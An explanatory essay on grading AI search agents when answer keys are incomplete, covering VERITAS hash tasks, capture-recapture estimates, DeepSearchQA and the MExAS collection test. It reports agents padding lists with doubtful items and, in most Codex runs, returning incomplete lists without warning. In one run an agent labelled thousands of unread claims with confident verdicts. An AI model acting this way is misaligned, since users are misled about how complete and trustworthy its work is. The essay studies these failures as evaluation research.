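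The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest for automated systems that find and repair security flaws. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran it, reports that systems in the final found 54 different planted flaws and 18 real ones that nobody had planted. A grader using only the list of planted flaws would have counted those 18, a quarter of the total, as mistakes.

The organisers instead gave points for the real flaws too, as *PatchIsland* (2026) explains. They could do this because competitors had to prove each flaw by submitting an input that makes the program crash, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A judge could run that input without knowing whether anyone had planted the flaw. To discourage guessing, the rules reduced the score of systems with many wrong submissions. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, puts the reduction at 6% for a system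 that was right half the time and 13% for one that was right 40% of the time. The organisers could calculate recall only for the planted flaws, because they couldn't tell how many real flaws no system had found.

A tester might be able to estimate the number of real items by planting others. If a system finds 40 of 50 planted bugs and 16 real ones, the tester could assume that it found 80% of both, which would mean there are 20 real bugs. This works only if the two kinds are equally hard to find. If real bugs are harder to find, the estimate is too low. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests reviews of code for computer chips, twelve models missed 28 of 504 bugs that had arisen when language models wrote the code, but only 9 of 504 planted in the same designs, possibly because a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while the others are in code written to look right.

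Testers who want realistic bugs can take them from a project's history instead, but then the key is no longer complete. Paina and colleagues took January 2025 versions of 20 projects, and their key was the 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. No agent had a precision above 8.1% or a recall above 20.8%. But a panel of judge models examined a sample of the reported bugs that weren't in the key and found that 84% were real. A human grader agreed with 93% of the panel's firm verdicts.

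Paina and colleagues estimated that the maintainers would eventually fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the bugs present in January 2025, depending on the statistical model and whether the period was five or ten years. Because of the gap in the key, even an agent that found exactly those bugs would have a precision of only 26% to 47%.

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach with 4,068 bugs from 100 projects, but did not penalize agents for extra fixes, because a fix outside the key might repair a real bug that nobody had recorded. An agent's score for a project falls to zero if it breaks any test that passed before, which discourages random changes to the code. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs in the key. On a sample of 20 projects, it fixed 75.3% when it also received the original bug reports, so most of its difficulty lay in finding the bugs.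 The 4.7% is its recall on bugs that maintainers had noticed and repaired, and the agent may have fixed other real bugs that earned no credit.

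## Can the check on completeness be replaced?

Nobody can list every real bug in a large program or every song by a little-known singer, but test designers may still want to know how thoroughly a model searches for them. One option is to ask the model to find a single well-hidden item instead, which is easy to grade. Another is to keep the list and estimate how many items are missing from it.

### One short answer that is hard to find

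OpenAI's BrowseComp takes the first option. Human trainers wrote its 1,266 questions to be hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). The designers also confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research couldn't solve them. *FALCA* (2026) points out that an agent usually can't get the answer by searching for the question's words, and that it has to rule out plausible candidates that meet only some of the conditions. Annotators for *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test in the same format, had to write questions with a single answer that doesn't change over time.

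Short answers also leak easily. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that BrowseComp's questions and answers now appear in papers, leaderboards and logs, so a model might be able to answer without searching.

A correct answer doesn't show that the agent searched everywhere, because it can stop as soon as a candidate fits all the clues. Wu and colleagues add that the agent may need to do little more than type the clues into a search engine. In their example, someone wants the songs Taylor Swift released with other artists in 2012. Searching for those conditions brings up "Both of Us", which their illustration marks as correct. But the search misses other songs that fit, such as Swift's duets with Ed Sheeran and Gary Lightbody on her 2012 album *Red*.

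### Hiding the target behind a hash

VERITAS, which Wu and colleagues published in July 2026, replaces such clues with one that a search engine can't use. A *hash* is a fixed-length code that a program computes from text. VERITAS uses a standard method, MD5, which turns any text into 32 characters. The same text always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. The only practical way to recover the text from its code is to guess texts, hash each one and look for a match.

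A simple task works like this:

1. The designer picks one item from a large set, such as the AI models that Google has published on Hugging Face, and computes the hash of its name.
2. The question gives the hash and asks which of Google's models it belongs to.
3. The agent collects the names of Google's models and runs a program that hashes each one.
4. The agent returns the name whose hash matches, and the grader compares it with the stored name.

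The hash is useless as a search query because web pages about the model don't contain it and it carries no information about the model. Any name could be the target, so the agent has to keep collecting names until it has the right one.

The designer needs to know only one item to set the task, and an agent doesn't lose marks for finding items that the designer missed. But the designer can only choose targets from the items they know. If the designer's list of a singer's songs lacks ten obscure recordings, none of them will be the target, and an agent that always misses them can still get a perfect score.

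### How much searching one target requires

Suppose a set has N items, k of them are targets, and the agent checks items in random order. Wu and colleagues give two formulas:

- the last target turns up, on average, at position k(N + 1)/(k + 1)
- an agent that checks only T of the N items finds all k targets with a probability of about (T/N)ᵏ

The table applies the formulas to a set of 200 items. The last two columns use the exact version of the second formula, which accounts for the agent not checking any item twice.

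| Targets (k) | Average position of the last target | Chance of success after checking 100 items | Chance of success after checking 190 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.5 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 160.8 | 6% | 81% |
| 16 | 189.2 | under 0.01% | 43% |

With one target, the agent searches only half the set on average. An agent that always misses 10 of the 200 items would fail every find-all task on this set under exact-set match, but would pass 95% of the one-target tasks. Over many such tasks, the pass rate estimates recall on the items the designer knew about.

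### What VERITAS found

VERITAS has four levels of difficulty. The Easy level uses one source, as in the Hugging Face example. At the Medium level, the agent completes seven separate searches, and one of the results has the given hash. The Hard level hashes a detail of the item, such as the first line of a song's lyrics, instead of its name, so the agent has to open a page for every candidate. Extra Hard tasks combine seven searches of that kind.

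Wu and colleagues skipped the Easy level and gave nine models four attempts at each of the other tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that a model solved at least once.

| Level | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 47.5% | 30.0% | 2.5–17.9% |
| Hard | 32.7% | 36.7% | 2.4–14.3% |
| Extra Hard | 20.0% | 6.7% | 0–3.6% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. Four of the nine models did better on Hard than on Medium, although the paper reports that success falls consistently from Medium to Hard to Extra Hard. Some of this may be chance, because the test was probably small. Most of the percentages fit about 40 Medium, 49 Hard and 30 Extra Hard tasks, so GPT-5's 20% on Extra Hard would be six tasks.

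The models did search more than they had on *WideSearch*. GPT-5 averaged 57 searches and page visits per attempt, up from 40, and the open-weight model Qwen3-235B averaged 24, up from 6. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the hash removes shortcuts.

It doesn't remove all of them. The answer to one sample Medium task is "1.19.5", a version number of the software library NumPy. A program could hash all one million version numbers from 0.0.0 to 99.99.99 within seconds and find the match without searching. A model could also hash song titles it memorized during training.

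An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to its search. In one run printed in the paper, an agent had to find four of Google's most popular software projects. It hashed six names from a quick search, found no match and gave up. The four hashes in its code are not the four in the question, so even a complete list of candidates would not have helped. The paper instead attributes the failure to the short list.

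### Is finding one item equivalent to finding them all?

Wu and colleagues call the two tasks "computationally equivalent". They are right about how the work grows, since doubling the size of the set doubles the average search in both cases. To test the claim, they gave Gemini 3 Pro tasks with different numbers of targets. It found a single target 43.0% of the time, all four targets 29.1% of the time and all sixteen 22.1% of the time, the same success rate as when it had to list the whole set.

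Success with one target was therefore nearly twice as common as a complete list. The success rate with sixteen targets was much closer to the rate for complete lists, although the exact match is partly luck. The percentages are consistent with 86 attempts at each setting, which would give each one a margin of error of about nine or ten percentage points.

The decline was also far slower than the formula predicts. If the agent had found a random 43% of the items in every run, it would have found every target about 3% of the time when there were four, and almost never when there were sixteen. Wu and colleagues explain that some runs collect all or nearly all of the list, so they succeed however many targets there are. In one run they print, for example, the agent requested Google's models through Hugging Face's interface and got over a hundred names at once.

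Find-all tasks also test whether an agent stops searching at the right time. An agent looking for KAF's radio shows gets no signal when it has found the last one, whereas a matching hash signals that the agent has finished. To address this, Wu and colleagues let each agent run code only once, so it must decide that it has enough candidates before it can check any of them. This restores part of the stopping decision. They excluded commercial products such as ChatGPT because they could not impose the rule on them.

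Even with the rule, VERITAS doesn't measure precision. An agent can hash a thousand wrong names along with the right one and still pass, but a user who asked for a list would have to read every name.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

The second option starts from ordinary lists. *Capture-recapture* estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to C. G. J. Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and releases them. If 40% of a later catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

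The same reasoning works for two searches. Suppose search A finds 40 items, search B finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. B found 24 of A's 40 items, or 60%. If B also found 60% of everything else, its 30 items are 60% of the total, so there are 50 in all:

- estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50
- different items found = 40 + 30 − 24 = 46
- estimated number missing = 50 − 46 = 4

The estimated recall is 80% for A, 60% for B and 92% for the two together, although nobody has a complete list.

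This simple formula gives no margin of error. Webster and Kemp derive a version that does, and for these numbers it gives about 5 missing items with a standard deviation of 3.4, so the lists could easily be missing one item or eight. They also warn against using the simple formula when the lists are identical, because it then gives zero missing items, or when the lists share no items, because it then gives an infinite number.

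### Why the estimate is often too low

The calculation assumes that every item is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. Suppose the true set has 80 items, 30 well known and 50 obscure, and each search finds 90% of the well-known items and 10% of the obscure ones. Each search then finds 32 items. The two searches share about 25 of these, so the estimated total is about 41. Each search appears to have a recall of 78%, but its real recall is 40%.

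*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes an early example from 1998, when Lawrence and Giles estimated the size of the Web by comparing the pages covered by six search engines. They treated their estimate as a minimum because they knew that the engines tended to cover the same pages. In 2004, Dobra and Fienberg reanalysed the data with a method that allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, and got a figure about 2.5 times as large.

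*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) searched a sample of 2,000 markets in two ways. A keyword search picked out 49 markets, a search by meaning picked out 56, and 30 were in both. The estimated total was 91, with a 95% interval of 78 to 104. But the paper notes that the two methods tend to pick the same markets. The interval doesn't account for this, so the true total could be above 104.

More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error. Theodoro (2026) reviews the literature in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* and notes that the total can't be worked out without an assumption that can't be tested with the data. Using two language models would probably give too low an estimate, since models tend to make the same mistakes. Combining a model's search with a human's, or with a different kind of source, might reduce the problem.

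False matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compared a text search of computer-checked mathematics with a complete index of 88,003 uses of named results. The text search picked up unrelated names that looked the same. These could not overlap with the index, so the estimate was 22% too high, or 14% with a better matching program. In the example with 40 and 30 items, adding six wrong items to B's list would raise the estimate from 50 to 60, as would failing to recognise four shared items under different names. A grader therefore has to remove wrong items and merge duplicates before using the formula.

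### Literature reviews, legal searches and crowds

Medical researchers who review all the studies on a question face the same problem as a grader with an open set. In one review that Webster and Kemp describe, two people screened just over 8,000 papers. One found 177 relevant papers and the other found 265, and 171 of these were the same. Together they found 271, and Webster and Kemp estimate that they missed about four more, for a combined recall of between 97.6% and 99.5%. But both people screened the results of the same electronic search, so the estimate doesn't include relevant papers that the search missed.

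Lawyers and criminal investigators also need to find nearly all the relevant documents in a large collection. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues developed a method that needs only one human reviewer (*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, 2024). Five programs that predict relevance in different ways take turns suggesting documents. The reviewer judges each document once, and each program keeps a list of the relevant documents it suggested.

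Anne Chao's formula estimates the number of items on no list as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number on exactly one list and f₂ is the number on exactly two. If most items are on only one list, there are probably many more on none. In Bron and colleagues' example, 120 of the collection's 2,481 documents were relevant. After 500 had been reviewed, the programs had found 92 relevant documents, with 40 on one list and 33 on two. The formula gives 40²/66, or about 24 missing documents, for an estimated total of 116 with a 95% interval of 103 to 145.

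That was close to the true 120 and showed that the reviewer should continue. Because the formula allows for some documents being harder to find than others, it gives only a minimum. A cautious reviewer can keep searching until the top of the interval is close to the number already found.

Another method in legal review resembles VERITAS. Reviewers read documents at random until they find ten relevant ones, then start a separate search that doesn't use them. The search stops once it has found all ten again. Because the ten are chosen at random, they can include obscure documents, whereas a VERITAS designer can choose only from known items. But the method requires a fixed collection to sample from.

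With such a collection, a grader can also estimate recall directly by sampling both the documents that a system returned and those it didn't, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes. Suppose a system returns 500 documents from a collection of 100,000, and 450 of them are relevant. If the grader checks 1,000 of the other 99,500 and finds two relevant ones, the system missed an estimated 199 relevant documents, and its recall is about 69%. This method needs no assumption about how the system searches, but with only two found, the true recall could be anywhere from about 39% to 95%.

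Trushkowsky and colleagues applied related methods to lists that online workers compile, such as the US states. The share of answers that appeared only once is an estimate of the chance that the next answer will be new. If 10 of 200 answers name a state that nobody else has named, that chance is about 5%. Workers named some states, such as California and New York, far more often than others, which lowers estimates of the total.

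A single worker who supplies many items can inflate estimates of the total. *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results* (2015) simulated one worker who supplied all 100 items in a set at once, and all but one of the estimators tested then gave a total far above 100. Language models also return many different items at once, so a tester should count how many lists contain each item, as Bron and colleagues do, instead of treating every item as a separate answer.

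### Could it help to grade language models?

Researchers have begun to use these estimates with language models, though mostly for other purposes. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how many items, such as mathematical theorems, a model knows but hasn't yet mentioned. The estimate compares the model's answers with what the model could have said, not with all the theorems that exist. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses Chao's formula to estimate how many useful changes to a prompt its search hasn't found, and notes that the estimate covers only those the same search could still find.

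Theodoro mentions two uses closer to grading. One estimated how complete a language model's security audit was, and the other used several judge models to estimate the number of wrong labels in a dataset. The second produced valid intervals, but they were so wide that they were no more useful than a count of the errors found.

Capture-recapture could improve the completeness gate in Jeong's *Ko-WideSearch*. The gate would pass a key with 11 of a set's 20 members even if the second agent found all 20. Capture-recapture would estimate the set's size as 11 × 20 / 11 = 20, which shows that the key has only 55% of the members. Like the gate, though, it can't reveal members that both agents miss.

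It could also be used to warn that a pooled key may be incomplete. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues pooled supporting documents from three agents. About 2,970 of these documents came from only one agent and about 420 from two. Chao's formula suggests that all three agents missed about 10,000 more, but this figure is very rough because it rests on only three searches.

A grader could use such an estimate to correct an average recall score, for example by dividing by 50 items instead of the 46 in the key. But the estimate doesn't identify the four missing items, so the grader still has to check any item a model returns that isn't in the key. If the task asks for the cheapest product, any of the four could be the right answer.

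## What do find-all tests show that fixed-number tests cannot?

Find-all tests show how well a model decides when to stop listing items. A fixed-number test cannot show this, because a model asked to name five items can stop at the fifth.

Gupta and colleagues raise a similar objection to tests with a single answer, such as BrowseComp. They accept that the format was a deliberate and effective way to make grading easy and objective, but argue that it rewards agents for going straight to one fact, whereas many real requests need broad coverage. One of their examples is a request for every mRNA vaccine clinical trial that began in 2024. The agent has to keep looking after it finds the first trial. When it finds no more, it has to judge whether there are none left or it has looked in the wrong places.

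Designers who avoid find-all tasks can reply that a score nobody can verify measures nothing. If a model returns more vaccine trials than the answer key lists, the grader can't tell whether the extra trials are wrong or the key is incomplete. This is a good reason to leave out open sets, but the objection is much weaker when the key is complete or nearly so.

### Stopping early and padding in DeepSearchQA

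Haas and Basu Mallick (2025) announced the release of DeepSearchQA in *Build with Gemini Deep Research* in December 2025, and the paper followed in January 2026. Some of DeepSearchQA's 900 questions have a single answer and others have a set of answers. To keep the answers stable, each question gives a date or relies on a source that doesn't change, such as the 2020 census.

Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the writer's answer. The team then compared the answers and, where they differed, decided whether the key needed correcting, a reviewer had made a mistake or the question was ambiguous. It dropped the ambiguous questions. Three additional searches are a stronger check than the one additional search in *Ko-WideSearch*, although reviewers who all consult the same source will miss whatever it omits.

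Gupta and colleagues sort every response into one of four categories. The table gives the results for the two best systems at release. The "partially correct" figures are the remainder after subtracting the other three categories from the total.

| Category | What the response contains | Gemini Deep Research Agent | GPT-5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Everything in the key and nothing else | 66.1% | 65.2% |
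| Correct with extraneous answers | Everything in the key and at least one other item | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Partially correct | Some of the key but not all of it | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| Fully incorrect | Nothing in the key | 10.0% | 14.1% |

The paper describes two opposite failures. Some agents find most of the items but stop before finding the obscure ones. Others pad the list with doubtful items to make sure it includes the right ones. On a question with one answer, padding means naming two candidates, such as "Brazil and Italy" for the winner of the 1994 football World Cup.

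The categories match these failures only loosely. A response counts as "correct with extraneous answers" only if it includes every item in the answer key, so a list that misses one item and adds fifty guesses is classed as "partially correct". The 10.3% figure therefore understates how often Gemini's agent added wrong items. A list can also be incomplete for reasons other than a bad decision to stop. On a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data, couldn't open it and gave up. Gemini's agent had the same problem, but it tried other sources and got part of the answer.

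One of Gupta and colleagues' examples seems to be mislabeled. The question asked which botanists with papers in an Oxford collection had never held a certain professorship. GPT-5 Pro listed the botanists correctly but didn't remove those who had held the post. Gupta and colleagues call this a failure to stop at the right point, but the model's mistake was failing to apply the condition. They acknowledge that a grader who sees only the final answer can't reliably tell how the agent arrived at it.

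F1 scores have risen since then. The best system at release scored 81.9, and Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* reports 95.0 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Many lists can still be flawed when the average is that high. If the imperfect answers had an average F1 of 80, they would make up a quarter of all answers.

In *DeepSearchQA search results on OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter counts a list as correct only if it is complete and has no extra items. Claude Opus 5 did best in the August 2026 runs, with 77.0% of 745 questions fully correct. The models could read only excerpts from search results, which probably lowered their scores, but the questions are public, so memorization could have raised the scores.

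With the same search engine, Opus 5 got 34.8% of questions fully correct when its search budget was one turn, 58.0% with up to five turns and 77.0% with up to 25. A low score on a find-all test may therefore reflect a limit set by the tester. To study how an agent decides when to stop, the tester has to give it more searches than it needs.

One of OpenRouter's printed runs shows an agent stopping too soon. The question asked which universities were in the world top 20, the US top ten and the world top ten for arts and humanities in the QS rankings for 2021. Five universities qualify. The model returned only Harvard and Yale, stated 55% confidence, and never searched separately for the US ranking. If the question had asked for any two qualifying universities, this answer would have received full marks.

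DeepSearchQA may also be going out of use at some companies. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 had a section on it, but the agentic search section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, lists only two tests, and DeepSearchQA is not one of them. High scores may be one reason, since they make new models hard to tell apart.

### MExAS puts the whole collection in a folder

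On the web, an agent can't know how many pages it hasn't seen. In MExAS, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, the agent gets a folder with every document in the collection. It can count the files and could in principle read them all, which would tell it for certain that it has finished.

The test has ten collections from fact-checking, programming, law and medicine, each with 4,676 to 290,956 documents. Labels from earlier research determine which documents qualify. Agents have to sort contract clauses and find statements that contradict the accompanying passage, programs that an online judge rejected, and clinical notes with a medical error. Between 3.7% and 8.4% of the documents qualify, depending on the question.

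For each of the ten tasks, Zhang and colleagues drew ten random samples, each containing half the collection, giving 100 query-collection pairs. The samples overlap, so the 100 runs are closer to ten tasks repeated ten times than to 100 separate questions.

The experiments tested GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. The agents could write and run programs but had no internet access. The first three columns of figures in the table are averages over the half-size samples. The last two come from a separate experiment that varied the collection's size.

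| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on 10% of the collection | Recall on the whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9% | 81.9% | 64.4% | 84.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 84.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.9% | 62.8% | 56.4% | 80.0% | 48.4% |

All three agents could judge individual documents well. When Zhang and colleagues gave them just 100 documents per task to classify, the agents' average F1 scores were between 92.9% and 94.0%. The researchers take the gap of about 30 points as evidence that finding the documents is much harder than classifying them.

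The F1 scores alone don't support this conclusion. Half the documents in the 100-document sets qualified, compared with about one in twenty in the collections. When qualifying documents are rarer, the same error rates produce more false alarms for each correct find. On the 100-document sets, Opus 5.5 found 93.4% of the qualifying documents and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. In a collection of 1,000 documents with 50 that qualify, those rates would produce 47 correct documents and 49 wrong ones. The resulting F1 would be 64%, the same as Opus 5.5's actual score.

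Zhang and colleagues make this point about precision, but not about F1. Recall is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how rare the qualifying documents are. It fell from 93% to 82% for Opus 5.5, to 70% for GPT-6 Astra and to 63% for GPT-6.1 Sol, so searching did make all three agents miss more of the answer.

The size of the collection explains much of the loss for the two Codex agents. GPT-6 Astra's recall matched that of Opus 5.5 on a tenth of each collection but was 28 points lower on the whole collection. Precision changed little with size, so a tester who checked only whether the returned documents were correct would have seen almost no difference between an agent's results on 10% of the documents and its results on all of them.

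### Why rules miss documents

The Codex agents usually looked at a small sample of documents and wrote a program with rules for spotting the qualifying ones, instead of reading the whole collection. They ran the program on every file and adjusted the rules after checking some of the matches.

The largest collection has 290,956 pairs of a statement and a passage, and 11,638 of the statements contradict their passage. In one run, GPT-6.1 Sol first printed 295 pairs, then wrote rules to search for clues such as negations, dates and numbers. It returned 3,260 pairs, of which 2,057 were correct, for a recall of 18%. Almost 99% of the pairs had never reached the model in any form.

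The rules were useful because about three-quarters of the correct pairs were ones the model itself had not seen. But they could find only the kinds of contradiction the model had written them to detect. In a collection of claims about Wikipedia evidence, GPT-6 Astra's program looked for words in a claim that were absent from the evidence. It missed a false claim that swapped two reviewers' ratings, because both numbers appeared in the evidence.

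A similar problem arose with the computer programs. GPT-6.1 Sol ran each one on the sample inputs in its problem statement and investigated the failures. Of the 305 programs that the online judge had rejected, 221 passed all the samples and failed only on hidden tests, and GPT-6.1 Sol missed 197 of these.

When most of a qualifying document's text reached the model, the agent returned the document 91% of the time. That figure probably overstates the model's ability, because it often opened documents that its rules had already marked as suspicious. The agents could have read more. On the statement pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol read most of the text of 4,510 documents when it had a quarter of the collection, but of only 1,338 when it had the full collection, even though there was more to find.

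### Why reading everything produced padding

In 99 of its 100 runs, Opus 5.5 divided the work among sub-agents, which are further copies of a model, and the median run had more than 50. To save money, Zhang and colleagues restricted the sub-agents to Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model. On the full collection of statement pairs, 179 sub-agents labelled one chunk each, and Opus 5.5 reached 80% recall, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

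When Opus 5.5 combined the sub-agents' verdicts, it kept too many false contradictions. The sub-agents had marked 11,727 pairs as contradictions and another 5,161 as uncertain. Opus 5.5 checked 30 of the uncertain pairs, judged that about 23 were real contradictions, and kept all 5,161. According to the labels, only 26% of the 5,161 were real. Keeping them raised recall from 68.0% to 79.7% but lowered precision from 67.5% to 54.9%, so F1 fell from about 68% to 65%.

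With F1 at about 68%, adding the unsure pairs would raise it only if more than 34% of them were correct. Only 26% were, so adding them lowered F1. But the agent had estimated from a sample that 77% were correct, which would have justified keeping them, so its mistake was in how it judged the sample.

Opus 5.5 also caused padding through the instructions it gave its sub-agents. In one run on 2,338 clinical notes, it told them that perhaps half of the notes contained an error, when the true share was 3.8%. A second full pass, with the notes reshuffled and a new prompt, did little to remove the false positives. The final list had 87 notes that contained an error and 85 that did not, and both passes had flagged 71 of those 85.

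Opus 5.5's list was nearly complete, though, missing only three qualifying notes. In its final message, the model used the overlap between its passes to suggest that a few errors might remain among the notes it had called correct. This is an informal version of capture-recapture, and the estimate was about right.

Sub-agents didn't always read everything. For legal citations and drug reactions, Opus 5.5 first filtered the documents by keyword and sent the sub-agents only excerpts. Reading more of the text didn't guarantee a good result either. In one task, which was to find excerpts from court decisions that described a cited ruling wrongly, sub-agents received most of the text of 81% of the documents, but Opus 5.5 found only 34% of the errors, compared with 80% in the 100-document set. The weaker sub-agents may explain some of this difference, so it can't be attributed to search alone.

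Reading was also expensive. One run of all ten tasks on the half-size samples cost $317 with Opus 5.5, $173 with GPT-6 Astra and $36 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Zhang and colleagues compared these with a simple program that sent every document, in batches of up to 20, to GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model. The program cost $29 to run and had a recall of 80.8%, about one point below that of Opus 5.5.

The program was worse at rejecting documents that didn't qualify, with a precision of 43.5%. Its F1 of 54.5% was ten points below that of Opus 5.5. Not counting text it had already handled, Opus 5.5 used only about 1.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process), so most of the saving came from Luna's low price. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a stronger model recheck the documents Luna flags. On the statement pairs, this would have required rereading only about 7% of the documents.

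### Lists that don't mention what is missing

A user who receives an incomplete list can continue the search if the agent says that it stopped early. Zhang and colleagues read the final message from each of the 300 runs on half-size samples. In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, the message did not indicate that the search was incomplete.

The Codex agents included a warning in the other 16 runs. Of these, 14 were among their 20 runs on the statement pairs, the largest collection, and only 2 were among their 180 runs on the other nine collections. In one message about the statement pairs, the agent said it had individually reviewed only 6,150 of 145,478 records.

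In 72 of 100 runs, Opus 5.5 warned that its results might be incomplete. In another 27, it mentioned only a limitation of its method, such as the use of keywords. Opus 5.5 had the highest recall of the agents and also gave the most warnings, so a user who took the absence of a warning as a sign of completeness would have trusted the wrong lists.

The prompts asked for an answer in a file and didn't ask the agents to describe any gaps. Leaving out a warning is also different from claiming that a list is complete. But the prompts asked for every qualifying document, and most users would assume a list without a warning is complete.

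In one run, GPT-6 Astra reviewed about 2,500 of 25,252 claims about Wikipedia evidence, then marked nearly all the rest as not refuted, recording a confidence between 0.72 and 0.90 for each. It missed 404 false claims, including 269 whose text never reached the model. The output file had a verdict for every claim but did not show which ones the model had read.

### What a request for five documents would have shown

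The same runs give a rough idea of what a fixed-number test would have missed. On the court decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol's lists were 95% correct but only 24% complete. If the task had asked for any five qualifying documents, five drawn at random from such a list would have included 4.7 correct ones on average. That excellent score would not have shown that the model had missed about three-quarters of the qualifying documents.

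A fixed-number test could also have reversed the agents' ranking. On the statement pairs, GPT-6 Astra had 79% precision and 26% recall, while Opus 5.5 had 56% precision and 75% recall. Five random items from each list would have given Astra 3.9 correct answers on average and Opus 5.5 2.8, although Opus 5.5 found nearly three times as many of the contradictions. Agents that needed only five items would choose the ones they were surest of, so both would probably score higher. Even then, the test would not show which agent a lawyer or doctor should use to find everything.

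### Errors in the labels, and the difference from the web

MExAS inherits its labels from older datasets, and some are wrong. One label, for example, marks as correct a claim that the passion flower, *Passiflora*, is not in the family Passifloraceae. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6.2 Sol review 1,000 documents that the agents had returned but the labels counted as wrong. It judged that 58.5% of them qualified. The share was 95% for the collection containing the passion flower claim and zero for the legal citations.

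If we accept these corrections, the average precision of Opus 5.5 would rise from 61% to above 80%, and some of its padding might also be justified. GPT-6.2 Sol agreed with Opus 5.5 on 12 of 33 disputed statement pairs. If the same share held among the 5,161 unsure pairs, about half of them were real contradictions, and Opus 5.5 may have been right to keep them.

However, the review probably overruled too many of the labels for the computer programs (80%). The task was to list the programs that the online judge had rejected, which is a matter of record, so a program with a bug that the judge's tests missed doesn't belong on the list.

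The review covered only documents that the agents had returned. Some of the agents' supposed omissions may also be label errors, so the recall figures are uncertain too. But the labels stayed the same as the collections grew, so label errors are unlikely to explain why the Codex agents' recall fell from over 80% to about 50%.

Another weakness of the comparison between agents is that each model ran in its own company's software, and Claude Code has built-in support for sub-agents. The difference between writing rules and reading documents may come as much from the software as from the models. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this by swapping the software between models.

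A tester also can't use the results to predict recall on the open web, where an agent depends on search engines, meets pages it can't open and has no file count to show how much is left. Recall may be lower for these reasons, or higher when one page happens to list most of the answer. DeepSearchQA uses the web, but its questions often name the source to consult. An agent searching for all of KAF's radio shows has no source to rely on and no folder of files to work through.
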